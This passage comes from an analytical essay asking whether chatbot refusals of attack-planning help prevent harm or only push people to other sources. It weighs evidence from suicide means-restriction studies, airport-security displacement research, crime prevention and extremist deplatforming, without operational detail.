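| The gun malfunctioned | 2 |
| Someone killed the attacker | 1 |

Only seven of the 110, about 6%, changed their minds, but 91 of the plots ended because other people found out, generally before the plotter had to decide whether to go through with it. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of determination, though a defender of the substitution argument could read it that way. In one case, a 19-year-old student had studied earlier shootings for more than a year and bought two guns a week before his chosen date. Fellow students saw the guns and reported him before that date. He looks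 like Marcus, but nobody can know whether he would have carried out the attack.

Four of the seven who changed their minds had already begun the attack when they backed out, so even an attacker who has got that far may not be determined enough to finish. These cases don't show what share of attackers would stop early, after a minor setback.

Averted plots also introduce a different error, because some of the plotters would never have attacked. Winch and colleagues included any plot with evidence of preparation, even if that was only researching past shootings or writing down a plan. Averted plotters also differ from attackers in ways that have little to do with resolve. In that study they were about three years younger on average, and they more often had accomplices, which gives other people more chances to overhear something. Differences between the two groups therefore reflect which plots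 get discovered at least as much as which plotters were serious.

Most importantly, neither group includes people who give up on their own. A student who asks a few questions, gets nowhere and loses interest leaves no police report or news story. Refusals would mainly stop people like this, but no study of attackers or foiled plotters can count them.

The evidence so far makes the first premise believable for many attackers, perhaps most, but it can't show that nearly all would persist. To measure how many people a small obstacle stops, researchers need to compare whole populations with and without it. If a government makes a method of killing harder for everyone to obtain, the death figures will reflect those who give up, even though nobody can identify them.

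## What happens when a means of killing is taken away

Suicide prevention is the best-measured test of whether determined people switch to another method when one is blocked. Governments and companies have repeatedly made a common method of suicide less lethal or harder to obtain, which researchers call means restriction, and death registers show how deaths then changed across the whole population. If everyone affected had switched to an equally lethal method, deaths from other methods would have risen by as many as deaths from the restricted one fell, leaving the total unchanged.

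### Britain's change of domestic gas

Until the 1960s most British homes used a poisonous gas made from coal. Suppliers gradually made it less toxic and then replaced it with natural gas, for commercial reasons unrelated to suicide. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) examined suicide rates in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. Deaths from domestic gas fell markedly in every age group of both sexes as the supply became less toxic. Kreitman concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. But suicides by other methods generally rose, in some groups by a lot.

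The criminologists Clarke and Mayhew (1988) report in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none in 1975. Total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over that period, while most other European countries saw increases. In *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, the suicide researcher Lester also reproduces Clarke and Mayhew's counts for 1958 and 1977, which make it possible to estimate how many people switched to other methods.

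| Suicides in England and Wales | Domestic gas | All other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 | 5,714 |
| 1975 | almost none | about 3,690 | 3,693 |
| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of years. Between 1958 and 1977, the rise in other methods offset almost half of the fall in gas deaths. Between 1963 and 1975, it offset little more than a tenth.

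Half is probably too high. From 1958 to 1963, annual deaths by other methods rose by about 770, while gas deaths fell by only about 350. Even if all 350 of those people had switched methods, more than half of the rise would need another explanation. Annual deaths by other methods rose by about another 250 after 1975, when hardly any gas deaths were left to replace.

A tenth could be too low, because other methods might have become less common in those years if nobody had switched. It could also be too high, because rising unemployment could have caused some of the deaths that look like switching. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* reports a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by other methods from 1955 to 1980, though two series that both rise for 25 years will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other.

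Gas suicides in the Netherlands almost disappeared between 1962 and 1973, yet the total suicide rate rose by 31%, according to *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021). Switching to other methods can't explain that rise, because even complete switching would only have kept the total level. Gas had caused 14 deaths per million people, and the total rose by more than 20 per million. Clarke and Mayhew argued in *Crime as Opportunity* that suicide was increasing for other reasons in both the Netherlands and Scotland, which hid the benefit of safer gas. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many Dutch people switched, and a later analysis by Lester did find signs that some had.

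### Pesticide bans

Sri Lanka began banning its most dangerous pesticides in 1984. Lim and colleagues report that the country had about 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years. More bans took effect between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015, the pesticide suicide rate fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, and the total suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3. Suicides by other methods therefore rose by 0.3 per 100,000, offsetting only about 7% of the fall in pesticide suicides. An analysis of police and hospital data, *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, also found that some people had switched methods, to an extent that varied by age and sex, but that the increase in other methods was small compared with the fall in poisonings.

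These bans could save lives even if they prevented no suicide attempts, because people who switch to a less toxic product are more likely to survive. *Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier*, a study of San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, assumed that everyone stopped at the bridge would attempt suicide another way, and estimated the lives saved only from the difference in lethality. In the formula for counterfactual impact, this sets the share who find a substitute to 100% and lets only the number of deaths change.

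Lim and colleagues compared 29 restrictions on pesticides, gases and medicines in different countries. The median change was a fall of 1.18 deaths per 100,000 people from the restricted poison and a fall of 0.09 from all other methods. If everyone had switched to something equally lethal, deaths from other methods should typically have risen by more than one per 100,000, unless they were already declining.

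The researchers also plotted the two changes against each other, found no significant relationship, and concluded that nothing suggested the changes in other methods were more than coincidence. The plot can't support quite so strong a conclusion, and the medians are better evidence. The fitted line predicts the change in the restricted poison from the change in other methods, which moved up and down a good deal for unrelated reasons. That variation would flatten the line even if many people had switched.

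### Bridges and soldiers' weapons

Population figures can't show what happened to individuals. Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

Campaigners for bridge barriers often cite this result, and it is strong evidence against the idea that people simply go somewhere else. But a police officer or passer-by had stopped each of these people, and some then received care. They may also have been less determined than those who died. A chatbot's refusal is a much weaker intervention than physically holding someone back, so Seiden's 94% can't be used to estimate how many refused users give up.

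A barrier blocks everyone, including people whom nobody notices. Builders completed a net under the Golden Gate Bridge in January 2024. *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2025) found that deaths there fell from 2.48 a month before construction to 0.67 a month in the first year after it, a drop of 73%. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in* reports eight deaths in 2024 and four in 2025, all in the first half of the year. Staff and volunteers were also intervening more often than before construction, so the net may not account for the whole drop. Shin and colleagues had no data on suicides elsewhere or by other methods, so they could not test whether people had switched.

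*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether suicides shifted to other sites, using 17 studies of bridges, cliffs, railways and other locations. Restricting access cut deaths at the site by about 91%. Deaths at nearby sites of the same type barely changed, and deaths by the same method across the wider area fell by 23%. For sites of a different or unspecified type, the best estimate was a 19% rise, but the uncertainty ranged from a 10% fall to a 58% rise. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers, covering six studies, found that deaths rose at other sites, but by less than they fell at the restricted sites.

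Too and colleagues could not detect a change in total suicides. Their best estimate was a fall of 3%, with a range from a fall of 17% to a rise of 14%. The test was too weak to confirm or rule out full substitution. In Australia, such sites account for about 1% of all suicides, so closing every one of them would barely change the national total even if nobody switched.

In 2006 the Israeli army stopped many soldiers from taking their weapons home at weekends. *Decrease in Suicide Rates After a Change of Policy Reducing Access to Firearms in Adolescents* (Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2010) found that annual suicides fell by about 40%, from an average of 28 to 16.5. The fall came mainly at weekends, and weekday suicides did not change significantly. The numbers are small, and the army was also taking other steps to prevent suicide. But a general improvement in soldiers' mental health should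 have lowered weekday deaths as well. The soldiers had their weapons back within days, and most of those whom the rule protected apparently did not go on to kill themselves then.

In the latest overview of the field, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) brought together 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies. They found good support for barriers and for bans on hazardous pesticides. In the better recent studies, pesticide bans reduced a country's total suicide rate by 7% to 45%. However, they rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because the reviewers had not published a plan in advance or listed the studies they left out. The evidence on switching to other methods varied with the kind of restriction and was clearest for domestic gas.

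### When the thing supplied is information

A chatbot's answer is information, so the closest match in suicide research is a published manual. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City before and after such a manual was published. In the following year, suicides by a method it recommended rose substantially, but suicides by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

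A single city's total is too noisy to show whether the manual changed how many people died or only how some of them died. In a city with 500 suicides a year, chance alone moves the annual count by more than 20 about a third of the time, so a manual that caused 10 or 15 additional deaths could easily have gone unnoticed. If the manual changed only the method, as it first appears, withholding the same information would have saved nobody, which would be good evidence for the substitution argument.

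Total suicide rates have sometimes risen as new methods spread. Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011), in *Suicide epidemics*, studied three methods as they first became popular, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan, looking at men and women separately. Total suicide rates rose in five of the six groups, by 23% to 71%. The exception was women in England and Wales between 1975 and 1992. Few of them used the new method, and their total rate fell by 46%.

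One of the three methods was domestic gas, which spread as a method of suicide after the First World War. Between 1919 and 1935, men's gas suicides in England and Wales rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while their suicides by other methods fell by only 0.9. Other methods therefore offset about 12% of the rise among men, similar to the share of the fall they offset when gas disappeared between 1963 and 1975. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because the earlier period included the Depression.

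The Taiwanese case involves information more directly, because heavy media and internet coverage probably helped the method spread. Men's total suicide rate there rose by 71% between 1999 and 2006, and deaths by other methods rose too. But Taiwan's suicide rate had been climbing since 1992, years before the method began to spread, and the country was in recession. Thomas and colleagues could not tell how many of the people who died by the new method would otherwise have died by another.

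*Suicides Spiked After Death of Robin Williams*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, reports that American suicides rose by about 10% in the months after the actor died in 2014. Deaths by the same method rose by 32% and deaths by all other methods by 3%. If the coverage had only redirected people who were going to die anyway, deaths by other methods should have fallen. Most adults already knew of the method, so the coverage probably worked more through example and attention than through new facts. A chatbot that discusses an attack plan enthusiastically might have a similar effect, which a dry list of facts would not.

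The New York study is therefore the best direct evidence that information alone mostly changes the method, but it is one small study.

### Guns and other weapons

Research on violence against others is weaker than research on suicide. Killers have more ways to respond to a restriction than suicidal people do, and the attacks at issue here are so rare that researchers can learn little about them from a country's yearly figures.

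Zimring (1968), in *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?*, asked what would happen if people who attacked with guns used knives instead. In Chicago police records, gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill as knife attacks. Zimring argued that many killers had no settled intention to kill, so whether the victim lived often depended on the weapon. On this view, a gun restriction could prevent deaths even if the number of assaults stayed the same. Critics replied that people who are set on killing may choose guns, which would make guns look deadlier than they are. Zimring's point about intention doesn't apply to someone planning a massacre, who has usually already decided to kill. The weapon's lethality probably still matters, because an attacker with a less deadly weapon tends to injure fewer people before others can escape or intervene.

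Lester's review covers many of his own studies on guns, most of them using American data from the 1960s to the 1980s. American regions with more guns had more gun homicides but not fewer homicides by other means, which suggests that killers did not simply use whatever was available. Stricter state handgun laws had no significant link with gun homicide. Lester found clearer signs of people switching methods for suicide than for homicide, the opposite of what one might expect if killers were more determined than suicidal people. But these are correlations between places that differ in many other ways, and Lester often had to estimate gun ownership from indirect signs such as gun magazine subscriptions.

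Australia's 1996 reforms are the best-known test involving mass shootings. The government banned rapid-fire rifles and bought back hundreds of thousands of guns. Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016) counted 13 shootings with at least five deaths in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the following 20, although such shootings have happened since. Suicides and homicides without guns did not rise to replace gun deaths. Together, they had been increasing by about 2% a year before the reforms and declined afterwards, which suggests that something besides the gun laws was also reducing deaths.

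Nobody knows how most American gun laws affect mass shootings. RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* (2024) found good evidence that laws requiring guns to be stored away from children reduce gun deaths among the young. It found limited or inconclusive evidence for most other combinations of law and outcome, including nearly all those involving mass shootings. Steeg and colleagues came to a similar view on guns and suicide, where recent reviews suggest that restrictions help but report small effects and serious methodological problems.

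### Ingredients for explosives

Controls on the ingredients of homemade explosives are a closer comparison for planned attacks, because they target people who need days or weeks to assemble something. The European Union's 2019 regulation bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations unless their country issues them a licence. It also requires sellers, including online marketplaces, to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The regulation replaced weaker rules from 2013, which the EU said had reduced the threat but were not enough.

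A US National Academies committee reviewed the country's options in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (2018). Because bombers can respond to a control on one ingredient by using another, the committee looked at groups of chemicals and at the whole supply chain. It compared several kinds of retail control but could not estimate how many attacks any of them would prevent. It recommended more rigorous analysis before the government chose between them.

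There is no equivalent here of the British gas figures. Bombings are too few, and too affected by police work and changes in terrorist groups, for a simple comparison of attacks before and after a rule to show its effect. These controls plainly do create chances to notice a suspicious buyer, because a buyer who is turned away has to ask another seller, who may also report the attempt. A company that monitors its chatbot has a similar chance when a user keeps rewording a refused request, but loses it if the user moves to an unmonitored source.

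### When switching stays low

The suicide research suggests several conditions under which most people don't switch, or switch without the same result.

Coverage seems to matter most. The change of gas reached every home on the network, and a pesticide ban removes a product from every legal shop. Less complete restrictions have had less consistent results. Lim and colleagues found that bans on pesticides reduced deaths more reliably than rules that let licensed users keep buying them. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* examined four bridges with incomplete barriers. Deaths fell significantly at two and did not change significantly at the other two.

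Restricting a method also works only if many people would otherwise choose it and the alternatives are less lethal, less acceptable or harder to use. Most British kitchens had gas, and Clarke and Mayhew thought people chose it partly because they found it neither difficult nor repugnant. Suicidal people often prefer a particular method, so an available alternative may not be a real substitute for them.

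Finally, a restriction that merely delays someone saves a life only if the person feels differently by the time they could try again. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, a review of cost studies, warns that people may also switch *over time*, by making another attempt months or years later. Three cost studies in the review made very different assumptions about switching in general. One assumed that everyone switches, one that a few people do, and one that nobody does.

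### How far the comparison holds for chatbots

Many attackers plan for a week or longer, so they often take longer to act than the people the Israeli rule protected. A weekend's delay may have little effect on a plan that has already lasted months. A refusal could still matter to someone whose commitment rises and falls, if it comes at a low point, but a company can't choose the timing.

Information is also much harder to remove than gas or pesticide. A banned product eventually runs out, but anyone can copy a document for free, and one surviving copy can serve every reader. One company's refusal is therefore more like a barrier on one bridge than a change to the national gas supply. The barrier studies are still encouraging, because most of the deaths did not move to the next bridge. But a person can open another chatbot in a new browser tab, whereas another bridge might be an hour away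 and may mean nothing to them.

A chatbot can help with many methods of killing but is not one itself, so its refusal doesn't make the weapons any harder to get. Most of the shooters in the FBI's study had easy access to a gun. For people like them, a refusal removes much less than the British gas suppliers did. It removes more for someone whose attack depends on technical knowledge, especially if controls on ingredients or equipment leave few ways to make up for a mistake.

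All of this favours the substitution argument, and so does the New York manual study on its most natural reading. But the number of victims counts against it. A suicide ordinarily ends one life whatever the method, so a manual that only changes the method adds no deaths. An attack can kill one person or 50, depending partly on the method and the quality of the plan. If a chatbot's answer moved ten attackers from a crude plan to an effective one, the additional deaths would appear only in a count of victims. A researcher who counted attackers would still find ten, just as Marzuk and colleagues found no significant change in New York's suicide total.

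## What happens when terrorists and offenders lose one route

Someone who wants to hurt people can respond to an obstacle by changing the weapon, the victim, the place or the date. Terrorists should be especially good at this because they have a cause, often have colleagues and can choose from many targets. If the second premise of the substitution argument is right, closing one route should barely change the total harm they do.

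### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond to a closed route by moving to another place, time, target or method, or by taking up a different kind of crime. A user who opens another chatbot after a refusal changes only the source of the advice and can keep the same plan, weapon and target. This is probably the easiest switch to make, and research on crime seldom measures it.

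Diffusion of benefits is the opposite result, in which crime also falls on routes the authorities didn't block. Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016), in *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, attribute it to uncertainty. Offenders hear about a new security measure but don't know how far it extends, so they also avoid places it doesn't cover. A refused user might assume that every chatbot will refuse, or that someone is now watching him. But he can check the first guess in a minute by trying another chatbot, while a burglar can't check for hidden cameras that quickly.

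Displacement also differs from adaptation, in which new offenders find a weakness in a long-standing measure. Perry and colleagues give the example of the September 2001 hijackers, who exploited gaps in airport screening that dated from the early 1970s. The hijackers had not switched from another method or target. A safeguard can therefore work against the people it first stops and still fail against later ones, who may learn from others' attempts.

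### The rational-choice model

Much of this research assumes that offenders weigh up what they stand to gain and lose. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, express the idea as a condition under which a crime becomes more likely:

p × benefits > (1 − p) × costs

Here p is the offender's own estimate of the chance of success. The formula applies costs only when the offender fails, so it suits arrest and prison better than the effort of preparing, which an attacker makes whether he succeeds or fails. A refusal might lower p by leaving him with a worse plan, or might make preparing take more effort.

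The formula covers one crime at a time, but displacement depends on the alternatives. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses with scarce resources. If one type of attack starts to require more resources, a rational group shifts its effort to similar types. Defensive measures increase the resources an attack requires or reduce its chance of success, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of this research.

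Suppose a group has 12 units of resources (money, time and people) to use each year. A hijacking takes two units and a kidnapping three, and both serve its cause equally well, so it carries out six hijackings. New security then doubles the resources needed for a hijacking to four units. The group switches entirely to kidnapping but can carry out only four kidnappings a year. Attacks fall by a third even though nobody has given up, because the group was already using the method that needed the fewest resources. But if a hijacking kills one person on average and a kidnapping two, deaths rise from six to eight.

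Switching therefore leaves the number of attacks unchanged only if the alternative works as well as the original and takes no more resources. The number also falls if the group's total resources shrink, for instance because the police arrest its members. One person's resources may be a few free evenings and his resolve that week. The model usually treats resolve as fixed, so it fits Marcus, who has a gun and a chosen date, much better than it fits Leo, who changes his mind from day to day.

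### The hijacking studies

Between 1968 and 1972 there were 124 hijackings of American airliners, counting failed attempts. From January 1973 airlines had to search all passengers and hand luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten in the next three years.

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes (1978) tried to estimate how much of the fall in hijackings was due to screening and the greater risk of arrest. He related the number of hijackings in each quarter, and the time between them, to hijackers' chances of arrest and prison and the length of their sentences. Using only data from before 1973, he then projected how many hijackings there would have been without screening and with the risk of arrest unchanged. His main results imply 41 to 60 additional hijackings by the autumn of 1976, although his summary gives the upper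 figure as 67.

Landes also considered whether hijacking was just a passing fad. Hijackings outside the United States had fallen too, from 174 in 1968–1972 to 56 afterwards. When he included foreign hijackings in his model, the risk of arrest still mattered a good deal. American arrests and sentences had no significant link with hijackings abroad. These results are reasonable evidence against a pure fad, though other countries were also tightening their security.

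The main problem here is that Landes counted only hijackings, so a hijacker who turned to kidnapping would appear in his figures as a success. Many of the hijackers also had no wish to kill. In 1969, 96% of them were trying to reach Cuba, and Landes describes their aim as free transport. Someone who wants to get to Cuba gains nothing by kidnapping a diplomat, so he has at best a poor substitute for hijacking.

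In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler looked for the switching that Landes could not see, using quarterly counts of several types of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the count for each type from past counts of all the types, then tested whether the numbers shifted when a policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Incidents involving diplomats also fell, so the policy seemed to produce both displacement and a wider benefit.

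According to Perry and colleagues, the criminologists Clarke and Newman rejected Enders and Sandler's conclusion that screening had displaced terrorism. They thought Enders and Sandler had ignored how much the skills and purposes behind different attacks vary, and had treated terrorist organisations around the world as though they were closely connected. If one group stops hijacking planes while an unrelated group starts kidnapping people, the totals look like displacement even though neither group has switched. Perry and colleagues add that bombings of airliners did not rise to replace hijackings. This is weaker evidence against Enders and Sandler than it may seem, because terrorists in those years mostly hijacked planes to bargain with governments. Kidnapping also provides hostages to bargain with, but bombing a plane does not.

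Dugan and colleagues separated terrorists from other hijackers, classing hijackers as terrorists if they made political, economic, religious or social demands. They had records of 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003, with enough detail to closely analyse 828 from before 1986. They modelled the number of days until the next attempt, so a policy that worked should have lengthened the gaps. The percentages below are derived from their published estimates.

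| Hijackings analysed | Number | Change in rate of attempts after February 1973 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | −72% to −46% |
| Flights from the United States | 265 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| Non-terrorist | 700 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | −76% to +17% |

Dugan and colleagues concluded that the policies reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones. However, the best estimate is that terrorist hijackings also fell by almost half, though there were too few to rule out no effect. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and the researchers called the support for it weak. The study therefore doesn't prove, as a defender of the substitution argument might claim, that obstacles stop only the half-hearted.

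Some hijackers still tried, but their estimated chance of success on flights from American airports fell from 30% to 5%. Dugan and colleagues found no significant change in terrorists' success, though the sample was again small. They could not separate the effect of metal detectors from that of other measures that began within weeks, including more police at checkpoints. Like Landes, they did not look at other kinds of attack.

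The same study found that new attempts came faster after several successful hijackings close together, but not after a run of attempts counted regardless of outcome. Landes describes a hijacker who parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in 1971 and was never found. Seventeen others then tried similar ransom hijackings. All of them failed, and the attempts had stopped by the end of 1972. If success attracts imitators, an obstacle that makes one attack fail may also prevent attempts by people who never encounter it.

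Hsu and Apel (2015) came closer to testing whether the same people switched. They used the Global Terrorism Database to look for shifts in the methods, targets and weapons of terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors arrived. They found a complicated mixture of displacement and diffusion. Studying only these groups partly addresses the complaint about unrelated organisations, but it leaves out attacks that nobody could attribute to a group. The database also begins in 1970, so it covers only about three years of attacks before the detectors were introduced.

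Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) combined five studies of airport security, including Landes's. According to CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*, a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, they found about six fewer hijackings per period and nearly seven more incidents of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. This is the best single piece of evidence for nearly complete displacement, but it is weaker than five independent studies would be, because four of them used data from within the same two decades and so largely analysed the same attacks. The outcomes other than hijackings also included deaths, so subtracting one figure from the other is misleading.

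Research on other security measures is more favourable. Hsu's doctoral dissertation, *Unstoppable?* (2011), examined three measures against terrorism and found that they worked, mostly without displacement to other weapons, targets or types of attack. In *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* (2018), Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala reviewed ten years of research and found much support for making attacks harder to carry out, but thought displacement and adaptation needed more study. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, suggested more cautiously in its overview of the older studies, *Reducing the anticipated benefits or likelihood of success of an attack* (2012), that some defences reduce terrorism while others only move it.

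Perry and colleagues studied the barrier that Israel began building in 2002 between itself and much of the occupied West Bank. Because Israel built it in sections, the researchers could check whether attackers moved to the gaps. They also checked whether attacks shifted to Israeli settlements on the Palestinian side. Between 1999 and 2011, suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths declined, with little sign that attackers had moved elsewhere, and attacks also declined on the Palestinian side. In some places attackers turned to more opportunistic attacks that needed less planning.

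Perry and colleagues concluded that the barrier, rather than outside events, had probably caused these changes. But construction began at the peak of the Palestinian uprising, when violence might have fallen anyway. Their definition of the barrier also includes the patrols, checkpoints and military activity around it, and a chatbot's refusal has no comparable enforcement.

### Whether the replacement attacks were as deadly

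Terrorists who hijacked planes in the 1970s usually wanted concessions and needed their hostages alive, whereas assassins set out to kill. If metal detectors did move some groups from hijacking to assassination, the same number of incidents could have caused more deaths.

Todd Sandler thought that when governments strengthened buildings, terrorists attacked people instead. This shift may have led to fewer incidents but greater human costs, according to a summary of his work by the US National Science Foundation. He and Enders also linked the rising deadliness of terrorism to new religious groups and amateurs, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from better-protected buildings.

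Two later findings seem to conflict. Hsu and McDowall studied attacks on airports, aircraft and American diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001 and found that the attacks did not become deadlier as security improved, according to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017). But a study that START summarises found an 18% increase in fatal attacks on American targets abroad after September 2001, even excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. For other countries' targets, the share of attacks that killed someone did not change significantly.

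The first finding covers terrorists who kept attacking the protected targets, so it can't show what happened when others went elsewhere. The second might be evidence that replacement attacks were deadlier, and the researchers attributed it to American security measures. However, *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no support for the claim that security inside the United States had pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. The United States also went to war after 2001, which could have made its enemies more intent on killing Americans anywhere.

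If a chatbot refuses to help with a complicated plan, the attacker may switch to a simple one. Simple plans usually have less potential to kill, but they are also less likely to fail, so the switch can raise or lower the death toll. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the average effect.

### What ordinary crime adds

Ordinary crime provides many more tests than terrorism. In the 1970s, robbers in several American cities began targeting bus drivers, who carried cash. Perry and colleagues recount that these robberies fell sharply after bus companies introduced exact fares and put safes on board. Robbers could still target shops, but that involved different risks and perhaps different skills.

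Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Each observation was one check for one kind of shift, and an evaluation could include several. Perry and colleagues counted whole evaluations instead, and report that 68 of the 102 found no displacement and 39 found diffusion. In the 13 evaluations where Guerette and Bowers could compare gains and losses directly, when crime moved to nearby places, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction at the original site.

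The 26% is the share of checks in which researchers saw some displacement, not the share of offenders who switched, so it can't be used as s, the share of refused people who find a substitute. Ten offenders in a hundred might switch in every project, or all of them might switch in a quarter of the projects. Evaluators also tend to look where they have data, usually in neighbouring streets, so they can miss a burglar who takes up online fraud.

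Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in a later review of a different approach, which concentrated police work on small, high-crime areas. In the 78 tests they examined, crime was more likely to fall in the surrounding areas than to move into them.

Some scholars of terrorism, including Robert Pape and Mia Bloom, put much more weight on motives than on opportunities. If they are right, terrorists should switch to another route more readily than burglars do, because they want their goal more. Perry and colleagues reply that suicide and homicide also have strong motives, yet both depend heavily on the available means. This reply is more convincing for suicide, where the British gas figures support it, than for planned attacks on strangers. Neither side has evidence about people who can find a substitute without leaving their computer.

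There is another reason the encouraging crime figures may not apply to chatbots. Weisburd and Telep (2012) explain low displacement by offenders' ties to particular places, where they have learned how to exploit the opportunities and would have to learn again if they moved. Chatbots all work in much the same way, so a user who has learned to use one already knows how to use the next.

### Extremists who lose an online platform

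Removal from an online platform resembles a chatbot refusal more closely than airport security does, because an extremist who loses an account or channel keeps his beliefs, contacts and phone, and needs only a new platform. The studies measure different outcomes, though: how many people move, how large an audience they keep, and whether those who move become more extreme.

In November 2019 Europol, the European Union's police agency, worked with the messaging service Telegram to remove Islamic State channels and accounts. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (Amarasingam, Maher and Winter, 2021) compared the group's supporters on Telegram before and after the operation, which badly disrupted their network. New channels did not last as long, and posts circulated less widely. Supporters tried other messaging apps, but none took Telegram's place.

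This is good evidence of lost reach, but it is less useful for estimating how many people gave up, because a supporter can follow several channels, return under a new name or read elsewhere without posting. The operation was also much broader than a refusal, because it removed channels that supporters had spent months building, and Telegram kept removing new ones.

Studies of Reddit give a better idea of how many people leave. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined members of two of the forums that Reddit banned for harassment in 2015, one of which was openly racist. More of these members than expected stopped using Reddit altogether. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. But some of those who left may have carried on elsewhere, which Reddit data alone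 could not show.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One consisted of supporters of Donald Trump and the other of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. Many members didn't join the new sites, although anyone could do so for free.

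Signs of hostility and radicalisation increased among members of the Trump community who moved, but the researchers did not find the same pattern among the incels. Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, traced people whom Twitter or Reddit had suspended to Gab, a network with looser rules. These users became more active and more toxic there, but their potential audience shrank.

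A community can look more extreme simply because its milder members have left. Ali and colleagues largely avoided that problem by following individuals, but other problems remain. People may write more harshly on Gab because the site allows it and other users approve, even if their views haven't changed. They may also be angry about the suspension. And the study includes only people who moved, so it leaves out anyone who stopped because of the suspension.

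In *Disrupting Hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023), two researchers at Meta, studied the audiences of six hate organisations after Facebook removed known members. People at the edges of these networks saw and posted less hateful content. Those closest to the core briefly became more hostile, then also became less engaged over time. The study covers only behaviour on Facebook, and Meta has an interest in showing that its removals work, although the early backlash is unflattering to the company.

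### From groups to one person asking for advice

The best-supported effect of platform removals is a loss of reach, which hardly applies to chatbots. A propagandist needs an audience, and members of a community want each other's company, so a new site is less useful to everyone there if only a fifth of them follow. Someone seeking advice on an attack needs only one useful answer, and a second chatbot is just as useful to him if nobody else has moved to it.

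The finding that many people don't take up a free alternative transfers better. It contradicts any claim that everyone switches whenever switching is easy. But the people who don't switch are probably less committed on average, and very few members of any online community would ever attack someone. If a forum's activity falls by half, that doesn't mean half of its most dangerous members have stopped. The share who look elsewhere could be much higher among people close to an attack.

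Groups have advantages over a lone attacker. They can give a blocked task to the member best able to solve it, pass on what worked, and wait for years. A group that wants to publicise a cause also has many acceptable targets and methods. A teenager with a grievance against one school has fewer, and if his plan doesn't work, there may be nobody to correct it. But his problem is smaller. He only has to get the missing information, not get a weapon through an airport or rebuild a network, and other people's published experience can partly make up for having no colleagues.

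Attack totals rise and fall with wars, recruitment, money and policing, so we can't tell from a change in the total whether a particular attacker lacked a fact or where he found it. The metal detectors took effect at the point of attack, against people who already knew what they wanted to do, whereas a refusal comes earlier, while someone is still planning. Physical security could therefore cause little displacement even if refused users nearly always find another source.

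Evidence that some people become more extreme after moving could matter even if the effect is small. In the earlier invented example, a slightly higher chance of attack cancelled the whole benefit of refusing. The platform studies can't show whether moving has an effect that large, because they measure hostile language, and most people who post hateful messages never attack anyone. The studies do suggest that both where refused people go and how many go there matter. Someone who moves from a chatbot to a forum full of admirers of past killers may get worse instructions but much more encouragement.

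## Whether search engines, manuals and forums give the same help

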